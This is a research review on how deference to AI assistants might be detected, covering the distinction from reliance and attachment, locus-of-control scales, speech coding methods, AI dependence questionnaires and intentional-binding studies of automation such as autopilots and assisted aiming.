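# Detecting deference to AI from how people talk about their decisions

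## What deference is and what would count as detecting it

Deference to an AI assistant means adopting its judgement or decision instead of forming one's own. People now ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their work, health and relationships. Researchers have started to look for signs of deference in what these people type, how they describe their decisions afterwards and how much control they feel over those decisions. Some deference is harmless or even wise, so the aim is to find the deference that harms the person.

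*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" as an example of the subjective personal matters that people put to AI. Suppose an assistant responds to someone's question by setting out some considerations and recommending that they leave. A month later the person has left, and a friend asks how it came about. The person might say "I decided it was time to go", "I talked it through with ChatGPT and we thought I should leave", or "it told me to leave, so I did". All three answers could describe the same conversation, and none of them settles how the person came to quit.

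### Deference and its neighbours

A person can use an assistant heavily without deferring to it, for example by asking for the arguments on both sides, weighing them and then deciding for themselves. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A person who asks an AI to collate arguments about a policy still controls what they believe, but someone who endorses a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it has handed over that control. Whether someone has deferred depends on what supports the belief afterwards. If the assistant points out that a pension vests in March and the person stays in their job until then to get it, their reason for staying is the pension, even though the advice prompted the decision.

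Delegating an action is also different from deferring. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act. A person who decided weeks ago to resign could have an assistant with access to their email send the letter without deferring to anyone.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) draws the usual distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. People often show one without the other, as when a tired person follows advice they do not much trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as a behaviour, which includes both adopting a wrong output and delegating where delegation is undesirable. Experiments mostly measure whether people accept wrong outputs, which requires a known right answer. A doctor who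 accepts a mistaken diagnosis has overrelied, but nobody knows the right answer to whether a particular person should quit a particular job. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that overreliance is harder to detect in such life choices.

Emotional attachment to an AI is also separate from deference to it. Someone can be fond of a companion chatbot and ignore its career advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, rates attachment (a strong emotional bond with the AI) separately from authority projection (treating the AI's judgement as superior to one's own).

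*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference as relying on another entity because it seems more capable than oneself, which covers many cases but probably not all. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds cases where people defer because accepting the output is easiest, or because misleading signs make it seem reliable. A participant in research by Cheng and colleagues gave a reason that had little to do with the AI's abilities: "I get decision overwhelm and want something else to take care of that".

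### When deferring is reasonable

Patients often defer to doctors, and there is a good argument that they should. *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* explains that a novice who defers to an expert is more likely to form true beliefs than one who reasons alone. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further, arguing that an authority's belief should replace the novice's own reasons on the matter. A more moderate view would add the authority's belief to those reasons.

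Many patients want to defer to their doctors. In *Getting the right fit*, Mansfield, Bryant and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 cancer outpatients in Australia about their last important treatment decision. A third preferred the doctor to decide, 15% outright and 18% after the doctor had seriously considered their opinion. Of the 95 patients who reported that the doctor had simply made the decision, 45 said they preferred that arrangement, and the other 50 would have liked at least to have their opinion considered. (The patients gave both answers after the decision, so the experience may have influenced the preference they reported.) A patient's report that the doctor decided therefore didn't show whether the patient wanted it that way. Mansfield and colleagues also cite studies in which patients who took a more active role than they wanted had more anxiety and regret, although one American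 study of over 800 breast cancer patients found better well-being among such patients.

People have reason to defer to a doctor because of the doctor's expertise. Expertise is harder to establish on a question like whether to quit a job, because the answer depends on what the person values and on facts about their life that the assistant has mostly not seen. Deferring to an assistant on such questions is therefore more doubtful, but not always wrong. Sharma and colleagues state that deference is not inherently problematic, but becomes so when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values.

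Unhealthy deference is deference that serves the person badly by their own standards, or that they would reject on reflection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's assistant should behave, contains a similar test. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", and the example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The same request would call for a different response if the person had said they wanted to improve their programming.

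The definition is based on the person's own standards, which seems right but makes detection much harder, because a chat transcript seldom shows what someone values, let alone what they would think after a month of reflection. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem and chose to measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it does so.

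### What it is to feel in control of a decision

The three answers to the friend are partly reports of an experience that psychologists call the sense of agency. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) defines it as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential division of it into two components. The feeling of agency is the faint background sense, prior to any reflection, that an action is one's own, as when typing. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer to whether they caused or controlled something, and it draws on context, prior beliefs and reconstruction after the fact. For example, someone alone in a room may judge that an action was theirs simply because nobody else was there.

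Everything the person tells the friend is a judgement of agency. Researchers usually try to measure the feeling of agency indirectly, for instance through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Kong notes that direct questions and indirect measures of agency often fail to correlate, so a result from one cannot replace a result from the other.

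Kong also distinguishes three levels at which a person can have a sense of agency:

- At the decision level, it is the experience of originating and committing to a choice ("I chose this option").
- At the action level, it is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement.
- At the outcome level, it is the experience of causing an effect in the world.

A person who says "it told me to leave, so I did" may have typed the resignation letter themselves and may know that it ended the job. They still have agency over the action and the outcome, but the decision doesn't feel like their own. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's sense of agency over decisions and leave measures of outcomes unchanged. If so, the standard laboratory task, in which a button press produces a tone, would not detect the effect. Kong reports no data on this prediction.

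In *Forced Yet Free*, a theoretical paper on magicians who steer a spectator's choice, Toida (2026) separates three claims a person can make about a decision, "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". A spectator can sincerely make all three and be wrong about the last. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) point out in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that people can also be mistaken when they feel in control of an automated system.

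### What people say and what happened

If what people say about deferring to AI can differ from whether they did, there are four possible combinations of the two. A simple language measure would treat "the AI decided" as a sign of deference and "I decided" as a sign of its absence.

| What the person says | What happened | Result of the language measure |
|---|---|---|
| "I decided" | They formed their own judgement | No deference: correct |
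| "I decided" | They adopted the AI's judgement | No deference: a missed case |
| "The AI decided" | They adopted the AI's judgement | Deference: correct |
| "The AI decided" | They formed their own judgement | Deference: a false alarm |

Missed cases may well be common. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used AI and compared their answers with their chat histories. Participants underestimated how often they asked the AI to judge or decide for them, and only 12 correctly named the role in which they used it most. These results concern requests and do not show whether anyone followed the AI's answers. Some participants may also have understood the categories differently from how the labelling software applied them.

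Medicine offers a closer parallel, because an outsider can listen to the decision being made. In *Clinical Decision-Making During Psychiatric Ward Rounds* (2021), Holzhüter, Schuster and colleagues recorded the ward rounds of 62 psychiatric inpatients. Observers judged that the doctors had mostly or entirely made the decisions in 56% of cases, and that doctor and patient had decided jointly in 33%. The patients mostly reported joint decisions. The observers could be wrong, since a recording of a six-minute conversation leaves out what the patient was thinking. But there is a plausible reason why patients would overstate their part. *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, a study of consultations about urinary incontinence, reports that patients are likely to feel involved if they can ask questions, express their views and reach an agreement with the doctor, and that it seems to matter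 little whether they then decide or delegate. A chat assistant lets people do all of this for as long as they like, so many people who simply accepted its recommendation would probably say something like "we thought I should leave."

False alarms can occur when people credit an AI with a decision they made themselves. They may be joking, avoiding telling a manager the real reason they're leaving, or honestly mistaken. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's emotional reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, someone who feels relief when the assistant recommends quitting may have discovered that they already wanted to quit. If they then say "it told me to leave", they are crediting the assistant with their own decision.

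A correct positive result shows only that the person deferred, not whether they wanted to. The 45 cancer patients who said the doctor had decided, and who preferred it that way, would all have counted as positives.

### What an indicator would have to do

An indicator of deference, whether a phrase, a questionnaire score or a reaction time, has to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results when different people apply it or the same person applies it twice. For text, the usual check is to have two raters label the same passages and see how often they agree. One rater may be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label text by written criteria.

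The percentage of agreement can mislead, because raters who favour the same label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the research by Holzhüter and colleagues, doctors and patients each rated whether the patient's involvement had been high or low, and they gave the same answer in 46 of 62 cases, or 74%. Kappa was −0.04, because patients answered "high" 54 times and doctors 52 times, and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. On the question of who had made the decisions, kappa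 was −0.08. Cheng and colleagues also report raw agreement of 74%, between one of their human annotators and an LLM judge, but their raters chose from nine labels and chance would have produced only about 11% agreement. Kappa there was at least 0.67, which researchers generally regard as substantial. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates, as "no deference" will in most collections of chats.

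Raters can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which an indicator measures what it is meant to measure, and one test of it is agreement with other measures of the same thing. In *Patients' and Observers' Perceptions of Involvement Differ*, Kasper, Heesen and colleagues (2011) had observers score 76 videotaped consultations about treatment for multiple sclerosis. On the 26 videos used to check reliability, two raters' scores correlated at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. But the correlation between the observers' scores and the patients' own accounts of their involvement was −0.01, partly because the observers scored the doctor's efforts to involve the patient rather than who made the decision. The patients' questionnaires correlated moderately with one another, but this is weaker evidence of their validity than it looks, because a patient who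 misjudges their own part in a decision will repeat the mistake on each form.

A stronger test of validity is whether the indicator predicts a criterion, meaning an independent measure of deference. Where right answers exist, a researcher can plant wrong advice and record who accepts it. For the job decision, the criterion would have to draw on something else, such as which way the person leaned before asking or whether the opposite recommendation would have changed their decision. Later regret is a candidate for the unhealthy cases. Sharma and colleagues treat remarks like "I can't believe I listened to what you said" as markers of harm that has already happened, but they warn that the absence of such remarks doesn't prove there was no harm, because people who regret a decision may never return to the chat to say so. Stated regret is also something people say, so it isn't fully independent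 of a language measure. No published study seems to have tracked wording, felt control and actual deference in the same people over time.

The share of messages asking an AI to decide can rise over time because individuals change or because people who always asked that way join the sample. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment potential rose over time in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and they name a shift in who submits feedback as one possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues had several years of messages from the same people, so they could compare each person only with that person's own earlier messages. Among messages on subjective personal matters, the odds that a message asked the AI for an interpretation, judgement, decision or wording still rose by about 40% a year.

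## Locus of control, from Rotter's questionnaire to the coding of speech

Locus of control is a general belief about whether outcomes depend on oneself or on outside forces. Simply Psychology's *Locus of Control* traces the idea to Julian Rotter, who introduced it in the 1950s. People with an internal locus expect their own actions to determine what happens to them, while people with an external locus attribute it to luck, fate or other people. If years of taking an AI assistant's advice led someone to believe they were not really in charge of their life, their locus should become more external, and a cheap questionnaire might detect the change.

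### Rotter's questionnaire

Rotter's 1966 scale has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents must choose the statement in each pair that they believe more strongly. In UC San Diego's online copy, one pair is "People's misfortunes result from the mistakes they make" and "Many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck". Choosing the second statement earns a point, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's scoring key. Six pairs are unscored fillers that disguise the purpose of the test. The other 23 give a total from 0 to 23, and a higher total means a more external locus of control.

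Forcing a choice prevents people from agreeing with every statement. But many people presumably think that mistakes and luck both matter, and the scale gives someone who leans slightly towards luck the same point as a convinced fatalist.

Rotter hardly asked about decisions, which is a bigger difficulty for detecting deference. Most pairs are about why things turn out as they do, such as why students get their grades or why someone becomes the boss. Five of the 23 scored pairs are about politics or war. Two pairs mention making a decision, but the alternative is fate in one and a coin flip in the other, not someone else's judgement. The pair closest to deference is an unscored filler about whether a good leader expects people to decide for themselves or makes their jobs clear to them.

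A person who quit their job because the assistant told them to could therefore still score as strongly internal. They might have followed the advice because they believe that what they do next will shape their career. In Kong's three levels, the scale mostly measures control over outcomes, while deference happens at the level of the decision.

### Whether an AI adviser is a "powerful other"

Rotter's category of external control was broad. His definition, quoted in *Differenzierung des Konstruktes* (1979), a German work on locus-of-control scales, includes luck, chance, fate, "powerful others" and events that are unpredictable because the forces behind them are so complex. The psychologist Hanna Levenson split the category in the early 1970s. Her measure, as described in El Centro Measures Library's *Locus of Control (LOC)*, has 24 items in three subscales, for internality, powerful others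 and chance. An employee who believes both that hard work pays off and that the boss decides who gets promoted would have to choose between those beliefs on Rotter's scale, but can score high on both internality and powerful others on Levenson's.

An assistant that recommends resigning is more like a powerful other than like chance, because it gives advice and reasons that the person can follow. But a boss has power over people whether or not they accept it. The assistant has no such power over the person's career, and the person can close the window or keep asking until the answer changes. An AI system that screens job applications fits Levenson's "powerful others" category much better, and an applicant it rejects may well score higher on that subscale without having deferred to anything. Some uses of an assistant are closer to chance, as when a person is tired of deciding and would accept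 any answer, including a coin flip. Deference to assistants could therefore rise a good deal without changing scores on either subscale.

### A drift that began before chatbots

If people's scores were found to have become more external since chatbots arrived, the change might have nothing to do with chatbots, because scores were already becoming more external decades earlier. *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) combined 97 samples of American college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14 (6,554 people). In both groups, scores became about 0.80 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) more external between 1960 and 2002. The average student in 2002 had a more external locus of control than 80% of students in the early 1960s.

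Universities admitted a wider range of people over those decades, which alone could have changed the student average but would not explain a similar change among children. Twenge and colleagues think the results fit a rise in cynicism, individualism and self-serving bias (crediting oneself for successes and blaming failures on something else). Many of Rotter's items are about politics, so some of the students' shift could also reflect falling confidence in government rather than a change in how they saw their own lives.

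A drift of 0.80 standard deviations over 42 years averages about 0.02 a year. At that pace, students tested in 2026 would be about 0.08 standard deviations more external than those tested in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, even if none of them had ever used it.

The drift was not universal and may not have continued. Entringer, Buchinger and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Changes in Control Belief Trajectories*, analysed five waves of a German survey with 42,158 participants and found that later-born adults reported more control over their lives than earlier-born adults had. The two results need not conflict, because the German comparison was mainly between middle-aged and older people. But they mean that researchers cannot isolate AI's effect by subtracting a single background trend. They would need a comparison group of the same age and country who rarely use AI, and earlier scores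 showing how both groups were already changing.

### Reading control from speech

Rotter's questionnaire asks people to choose between sentences that someone else wrote, while content analysis uses what people say in their own words. Viney and Westbrook point out in *Measuring Patients' Experienced Quality of Life* that it can be applied to any recorded speech from a patient. They also devised the origin and pawn scales, which code how speakers see their own behaviour. Speakers who see themselves as origins describe their actions as their own doing, and those who see themselves as pawns attribute their actions to forces beyond their control. This distinction is closer to deference than what Rotter's scale measures, because it concerns what people did rather than how things turned out.

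The coder goes through a transcript clause by clause, looking for remarks about what the speaker intended, tried or was able to do, and for remarks about outside forces taking over. The final score accounts for the transcript's length, since people who talk more tend to make more remarks of both kinds. In *Using constructivist-oriented content analysis scales*, Viney and Caputi (2012) also offer a computer program for scoring transcripts.

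The norms for the scales come from 528 people, each in one of nine life situations. Reliability was satisfactory, and scores differed between the situations in ways that matched independent ratings of how people would experience them. A measure that responds to circumstances is more likely to detect a new habit than one designed to capture a stable trait. However, pawn scores also tend to rise with hostility towards oneself, so an unhappy speaker may sound like a pawn for reasons that have little to do with who made the decision.

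Content analysis of verbatim explanations, or CAVE, which Christopher Peterson, Martin Seligman and colleagues developed in the 1980s, considers only how people explain events. It has three steps:

1. A researcher searches a text for good or bad events that the speaker explains, and copies out each event with its explanation.
2. Judges who do not know who was speaking rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether the cause lies outside or inside the speaker, whether it will last, and how much of the speaker's life it affects.
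3. The researcher averages the ratings across judges and events.

Trained judges tend to agree well on whether a cause is internal and less well on whether it will last. CAVE scores match questionnaire scores more loosely, perhaps because the questionnaires ask about imaginary events and CAVE mostly uses real ones.

To see how the two methods would treat an AI-advised decision, suppose that the person who quit their job tells a friend: "I was miserable and couldn't decide what to do. I asked ChatGPT and it told me to leave, so I did. I've applied for six jobs since, but nobody has called back because the market's dead." A coder might mark it up like this:

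| Words | Origin or pawn | CAVE |
|---|---|---|
| "couldn't decide what to do" | Pawn (inability) | No explanation, so left out |
| "I asked ChatGPT" | Unclear | No explanation, so left out |
| "it told me to leave, so I did" | Pawn (someone else's instruction) | External cause, around 1, but only if leaving counts as good or bad |
| "I've applied for six jobs" | Origin (effort) | No explanation, so left out |
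| "nobody has called back because the market's dead" | Pawn (outside forces) | Bad event with an external cause, around 1 |

The passage is coded mostly as pawn, which seems a fair description of how the speaker talks. But one of the three pawn remarks is about the job market, and another describes how the speaker felt before the AI was involved. The third would get the same code if a sister or a priest had given the advice. A coder looking for deference to AI would also have to record which outside force the speaker names.

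CAVE may leave out the most relevant sentence in the passage, because its judges rate only good or bad events and the speaker does not say whether leaving was good or bad. If the speaker later regretted leaving, the judges would rate the same sentence as a bad event with an external cause. Self-serving bias makes this worse. People have more reason to say "it told me to" once a decision has gone badly, so the rating could falsely suggest deference.

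### Questionnaires about dependence on AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about AI directly. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) developed a scale for this, AIDep-22, in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*. Students rate 22 statements about using AI for academic work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scale's four parts cover emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. The researchers tested it on two samples of 400 undergraduates at one university in south-west China.

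The "loss of control" part mostly measures failure to limit one's use of AI, rather than deference to it. The researchers adapted its items from scales for mobile phone addiction, and a typical one is "I know I shouldn't rely too much on AI, but I can't control myself". The statement closest to deference, about "letting AI make judgments and decisions for me", belongs to the cognitive dependence part. Scores on the two parts correlated at only 0.21, so either one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. This is not very surprising, since people can use AI heavily without deferring to it, and someone who consults an assistant once a year may still quit their job because of its answer.

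AIDep-22 is reliable in the sense that answers to its items are consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for the whole scale. The evidence of validity is weaker. Students who scored higher had less confidence in their academic abilities (a correlation of −0.46), used AI in more varied ways (0.48) and used it more often (0.37). But the students also reported their AI use by questionnaire, and people can misjudge how often they ask an AI to decide. Wu and colleagues did not test whether high scorers accepted more wrong answers or followed more advice.

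The scale may also count sensible users as dependent. A student who agrees that they rely on AI's functions to improve their learning efficiency gets a higher score, although many people would, on reflection, endorse that kind of reliance. An average of 3.5 or more on the answer scale counts as high dependence, but harm is not known to begin at that level.

Other researchers use similar names for different things, so findings about "AI dependence" from one questionnaire may not carry over to another. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines AI dependency as a habit of building AI into one's routine thinking and distinguishes it from addiction and loss of control, though its 15-item scale began as an adaptation of the Internet Addiction Test.

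### Locus of control and attitudes to AI

In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) combined a locus-of-control scale with questions about AI, but they asked about fear rather than deference. In July 2023 they surveyed 1,849 people in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, recruited through a link shared through social networks. The average age was 21, and about three quarters were women. External locus correlated with fear of AI and autonomous robots at 0.11, and internal locus at 0.04. External locus therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in fear.

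The true relationship could be stronger, because the scale had only two items for external locus and their alpha was 0.45. Unreliable measures dilute correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and the fear scale's alpha was 0.77:

0.11 / √(0.45 × 0.77) ≈ 0.19

Even using the corrected figure, external locus would account for less than 4% of the variation. Fear is also a poor proxy for deference, since a frightened person may refuse to use an assistant at all.

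People with an external locus might defer to AI less than others do, contrary to what one would expect. Kerbage and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with an internal locus trusted AI more and engaged with it more. If the same is true of chat assistants, a researcher who treated an external locus as a warning sign would be looking for deference in the wrong people. Religious belief may also affect scores. The four-item scale includes the statement "Fate often gets in the way of my plans", and Kerbage and colleagues note research linking belief in fate among Muslims to a more external locus. A devout person could therefore score as external without ever having taken advice from an AI.

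### Whether a general trait can register one tool

Scores for control beliefs can change after major events. Entringer and colleagues found that people reported less control after unemployment or disability. An assistant's influence on a few decisions usually affects someone's life much less, and to be detected it would have to change their answers to questions about luck, grades and world affairs.

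If one student in ten began deferring to an assistant and therefore chose the external answer on two more of Rotter's 23 scored pairs, the effect on those students would be large, but the average for all students would rise by only 0.2 points. If the standard deviation were four points, that would be 0.05 standard deviations, about what the drift in the American data would produce in two and a half years. A large survey could detect a change that small, but attributing it to AI would be difficult.

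Rotter recognised that control depends on the situation as well as the person, as *Differenzierung des Konstruktes* notes. It would make more sense to ask about a particular situation, as Mansfield and colleagues did when they asked cancer patients about their last important treatment decision. A researcher could ask people to recall the last important decision they discussed with an AI assistant, then ask who made it and whether they would have wanted it made that way. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would be about deference.

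### Which way causation runs

If a survey found that people who defer to AI have a more external locus, there would be at least three possible explanations. Deferring might make people feel less in control, people who already feel that way might be more inclined to defer, or something else, such as a bad year at work, might cause both. Researchers could not distinguish between these explanations by surveying each person only once.

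Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether dependence on AI causes low confidence or results from it. In January 2026, Wu and colleagues concluded from their one-off survey for AIDep-22 that dependence undermines students' confidence. In July, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, from another one-off survey of 400 students, that low confidence drives dependence. Both conclusions could be true, because the first survey asked about confidence in academic work and the second about confidence in using AI. But a correlation is the same in either direction, so neither survey could have shown which came first.

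Both the July paper and the one by Zhu and colleagues use mediation analysis, which estimates how far the link between two variables runs through a third. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 576 students and found that those who preferred instant gratification or thought AI was effective tended to be more dependent on it. Their analysis attributed part of this to "erosion" of the students' confidence in their own abilities. But the students answered only once, so the survey could not observe erosion, which is a change over time. The model's fit cannot show whether confidence or dependence changed first either, because when a simple mediation model links all three variables to one another, it fits the data equally well with the arrow between confidence and dependence reversed.

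Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether their locus of control shifted before or after they began deferring. A randomised trial would be better evidence. Researchers could ask half the participants to use an assistant for personal decisions for several months and the other half not to, and measure both groups' locus of control at the start and end. They would need to ask about particular decisions as well as use a general scale. Otherwise, unchanged scores could mean either that the assistant had not affected people's sense of control or that the scale was too broad to detect the effect.

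## Time estimates under an autopilot and other automation

Questionnaires about control measure only what people believe about themselves and are willing to report. Many psychologists wanted a less direct measure and settled on intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. If binding weakens when a machine takes over part of a task, people's time estimates could reveal a loss of control that they would not mention and might not have noticed.

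### A keypress and a tone

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) first reported the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Their participants watched a clock hand rotate, pressed a key whenever they chose and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone. For comparison, they also judged the timing of keypresses that caused no tone and of tones they had not caused.

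People judged the press to be later, and the tone earlier, when the press caused the tone than when each occurred alone. *The psychology of volition* reports that this effect reversed when the researchers used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the finger move involuntarily, so that the movement and the tone seemed further apart than they really were. The binding of press and tone therefore appeared to depend on intention, and researchers began to use it as an indirect measure of the feeling of agency.

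The clock face is called a Libet clock, after the scientist who pioneered the technique. In a simpler method, interval estimation, there is no clock. People report how long the gap between the press and the tone seemed, either by giving a number or by holding down a key for the same length of time. This method cannot show whether the press or the tone seemed to shift in time, but it takes less effort and suits longer gaps.

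A small example shows how the clock method produces a score. The figures are invented.

| Event | Reported time when it occurs alone | Reported time when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypress | 10 ms too early | 5 ms too late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 5 ms too late | 23 ms too early | 28 ms earlier |

Total binding is 15 + 28 = 43 ms, so researchers would say that this person experienced the 250 ms gap as 207 ms. This total is realistic, since Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, reports an average of 43 ms among 19 participants who pressed a button to cause a beep. When they caused the beep by tapping their own arm, binding rose to 109 ms, which Coyle interprets as a greater sense of control.

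The comparison with events that occur alone matters. The person in the example places the press at 5 ms and the tone at 227 ms, a gap of 222 ms, which is only 28 ms shorter than the true gap. The other 15 ms of binding come from the baseline, because the same person would have placed the two events 265 ms apart if they had been unconnected. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, stress that people misjudge intervals for many reasons. Binding is therefore the difference between an estimate and a suitable baseline, since the difference between an estimate and the true gap shows only an error in judging time. Some of the best-known research on automation has no such baseline.

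### The autopilot experiment

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied binding in a flight simulator rather than with the usual laboratory task of buttons and tones. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft on a set path. On each trial, another aircraft appeared in the way. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command, and after a delay a message announced whether the conflict was resolved.

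The computer always detected the conflict. The researchers varied who did the rest:

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The delay before the message was 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms. Participants estimated it on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, three times for each delay at each level. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly).

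As automation rose, participants judged the delays to be longer and gave lower ratings of their own part in the manoeuvre. Both measures differed significantly between every pair of levels. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's time estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, so people tended to judge the delay longest at the levels where they felt least responsible.

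The most relevant comparison for advice from an AI assistant is between the first two levels. In both, participants turned the wheel and pressed the button themselves, and the only difference was who chose the heading. The delay still seemed longer when the computer had chosen. This suggests that people can experience their own action differently when they didn't make the decision behind it, much as someone might feel differently about a resignation letter if an assistant had recommended sending it. But the task required participants at the second level to enter the heading they were given, whereas a person who defers to an assistant could have ignored its advice.

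The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's figure came from only four points. Across so few points, two quantities that rise in the same order will often correlate strongly, even if they rise at quite different rates. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10 correlate at 0.89. Since automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings, a strong negative correlation was likely even if the two changes had separate causes.

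Under full automation, participants had no button to press, so they judged the delay from the green light instead of from their own action. Some of the change at that level may reflect the difference between timing an action and timing a light. This does not explain the differences among the other three levels, where everyone pressed the same button.

Berberian and colleagues' experiment had no passive baseline, such as a condition in which a machine pushed the participant's finger onto the button. The time estimates are therefore raw, and anything that made time seem to pass more slowly would have lengthened them. Waits may well feel longer to people who have less to do. If that stretched every interval by 10%, it would add 75 ms to the shortest delay and 225 ms to the longest. The experiment found a clear effect of automation at 1,500 and 2,250 ms and no significant effect at 750 ms, which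 is roughly what a general stretching of time would produce in a small sample. Berberian and colleagues propose instead that binding operates within a window that varies from task to task, but their data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Help with aiming, steering and choosing

Autopilots take over whole steps of a task, but a lot of software helps with a step that the person is still performing. Coyle describes an experiment in which participants clicked on targets with a mouse while the computer pulled the pointer toward the targets. A beep followed each hit after a random interval, and participants estimated the interval. The assistance had four levels, from none to very obvious. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports that participants still showed binding with mild assistance but lost a significant amount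 of it with medium and high assistance, even though the computer had correctly identified what they were trying to do.

Coyle suggests that there may be a tipping point before which a computer can help people without reducing their sense of agency. If advice works similarly, a person could take many suggestions from an assistant before feeling less in charge, and a measure of felt control would miss early deference. The experiment only weakly supports extending the idea to advice, because the assistance affected participants' hand movements but not their choice of target.

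Success can also hide a loss of control. Limerick and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and Srinivasan in which participants aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control. Binding fell as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when participants missed the target. Similarly, someone who takes a job on an assistant's advice might feel in control of the decision if the job turns out well, but not if it turns out badly.

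Research on driving has relied more on questionnaires. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a simulator study in which the system intervened only when the car strayed from the road. Drivers still reported less agency than when they drove without help. But in an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, assistance had the opposite effect. People steered a dot that lagged behind their commands, and the computer ignored any command that was a mistake. They had a stronger sense of agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command, apparently because they did better at the task.

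Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, came closer to studying advice. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two arrow keys to avoid it. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others they had to press the key the computer selected. On half the trials the computer also displayed a confidence level for each direction. A sound followed the keypress, and participants estimated the time between the two. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their control, because they thought doing so might influence how acceptable participants later rated the system.

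The results, from 34 people, do not fit the idea that binding falls as a machine takes over. When the computer displayed no confidence levels, participants underestimated the gap by 156 ms on trials where it chose for them and by 121 ms on trials where they chose for themselves. On the usual interpretation, they felt more in control of the computer's choices than of their own. When the computer displayed its confidence, binding did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trial. A researcher who treated weak binding as a sign of deference would have wrongly flagged the trials where participants chose for themselves in the first condition, and would have found no significant difference in the second.

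Participants also showed the strongest binding with the least reliable system, underestimating the gap by 159 ms on average, compared with 127 ms for the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more mental effort into working with an unreliable system, and that binding reflects this effort. If they are right, binding is harder to use as a measure of who is in control. They also calculated binding as the estimated gap minus the actual gap, which Kong and colleagues would call an error in judging time.

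Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used only ratings of control and found the opposite effect of reliability. Their participants earned money by inflating a simulated balloon and lost it if the balloon burst. In one experiment, a system warned of an approaching burst on 20%, 50% or 80% of trials. The 51 participants reported more control when warnings were more frequent, with average ratings of 3.5, 3.7 and 3.9 out of 7. Chen and Zhang attribute the disagreement with Vantrepotte and colleagues to the type of error, since their own system failed by staying silent rather than by giving wrong information. But Vantrepotte and colleagues measured binding, so the two studies may have measured different things.

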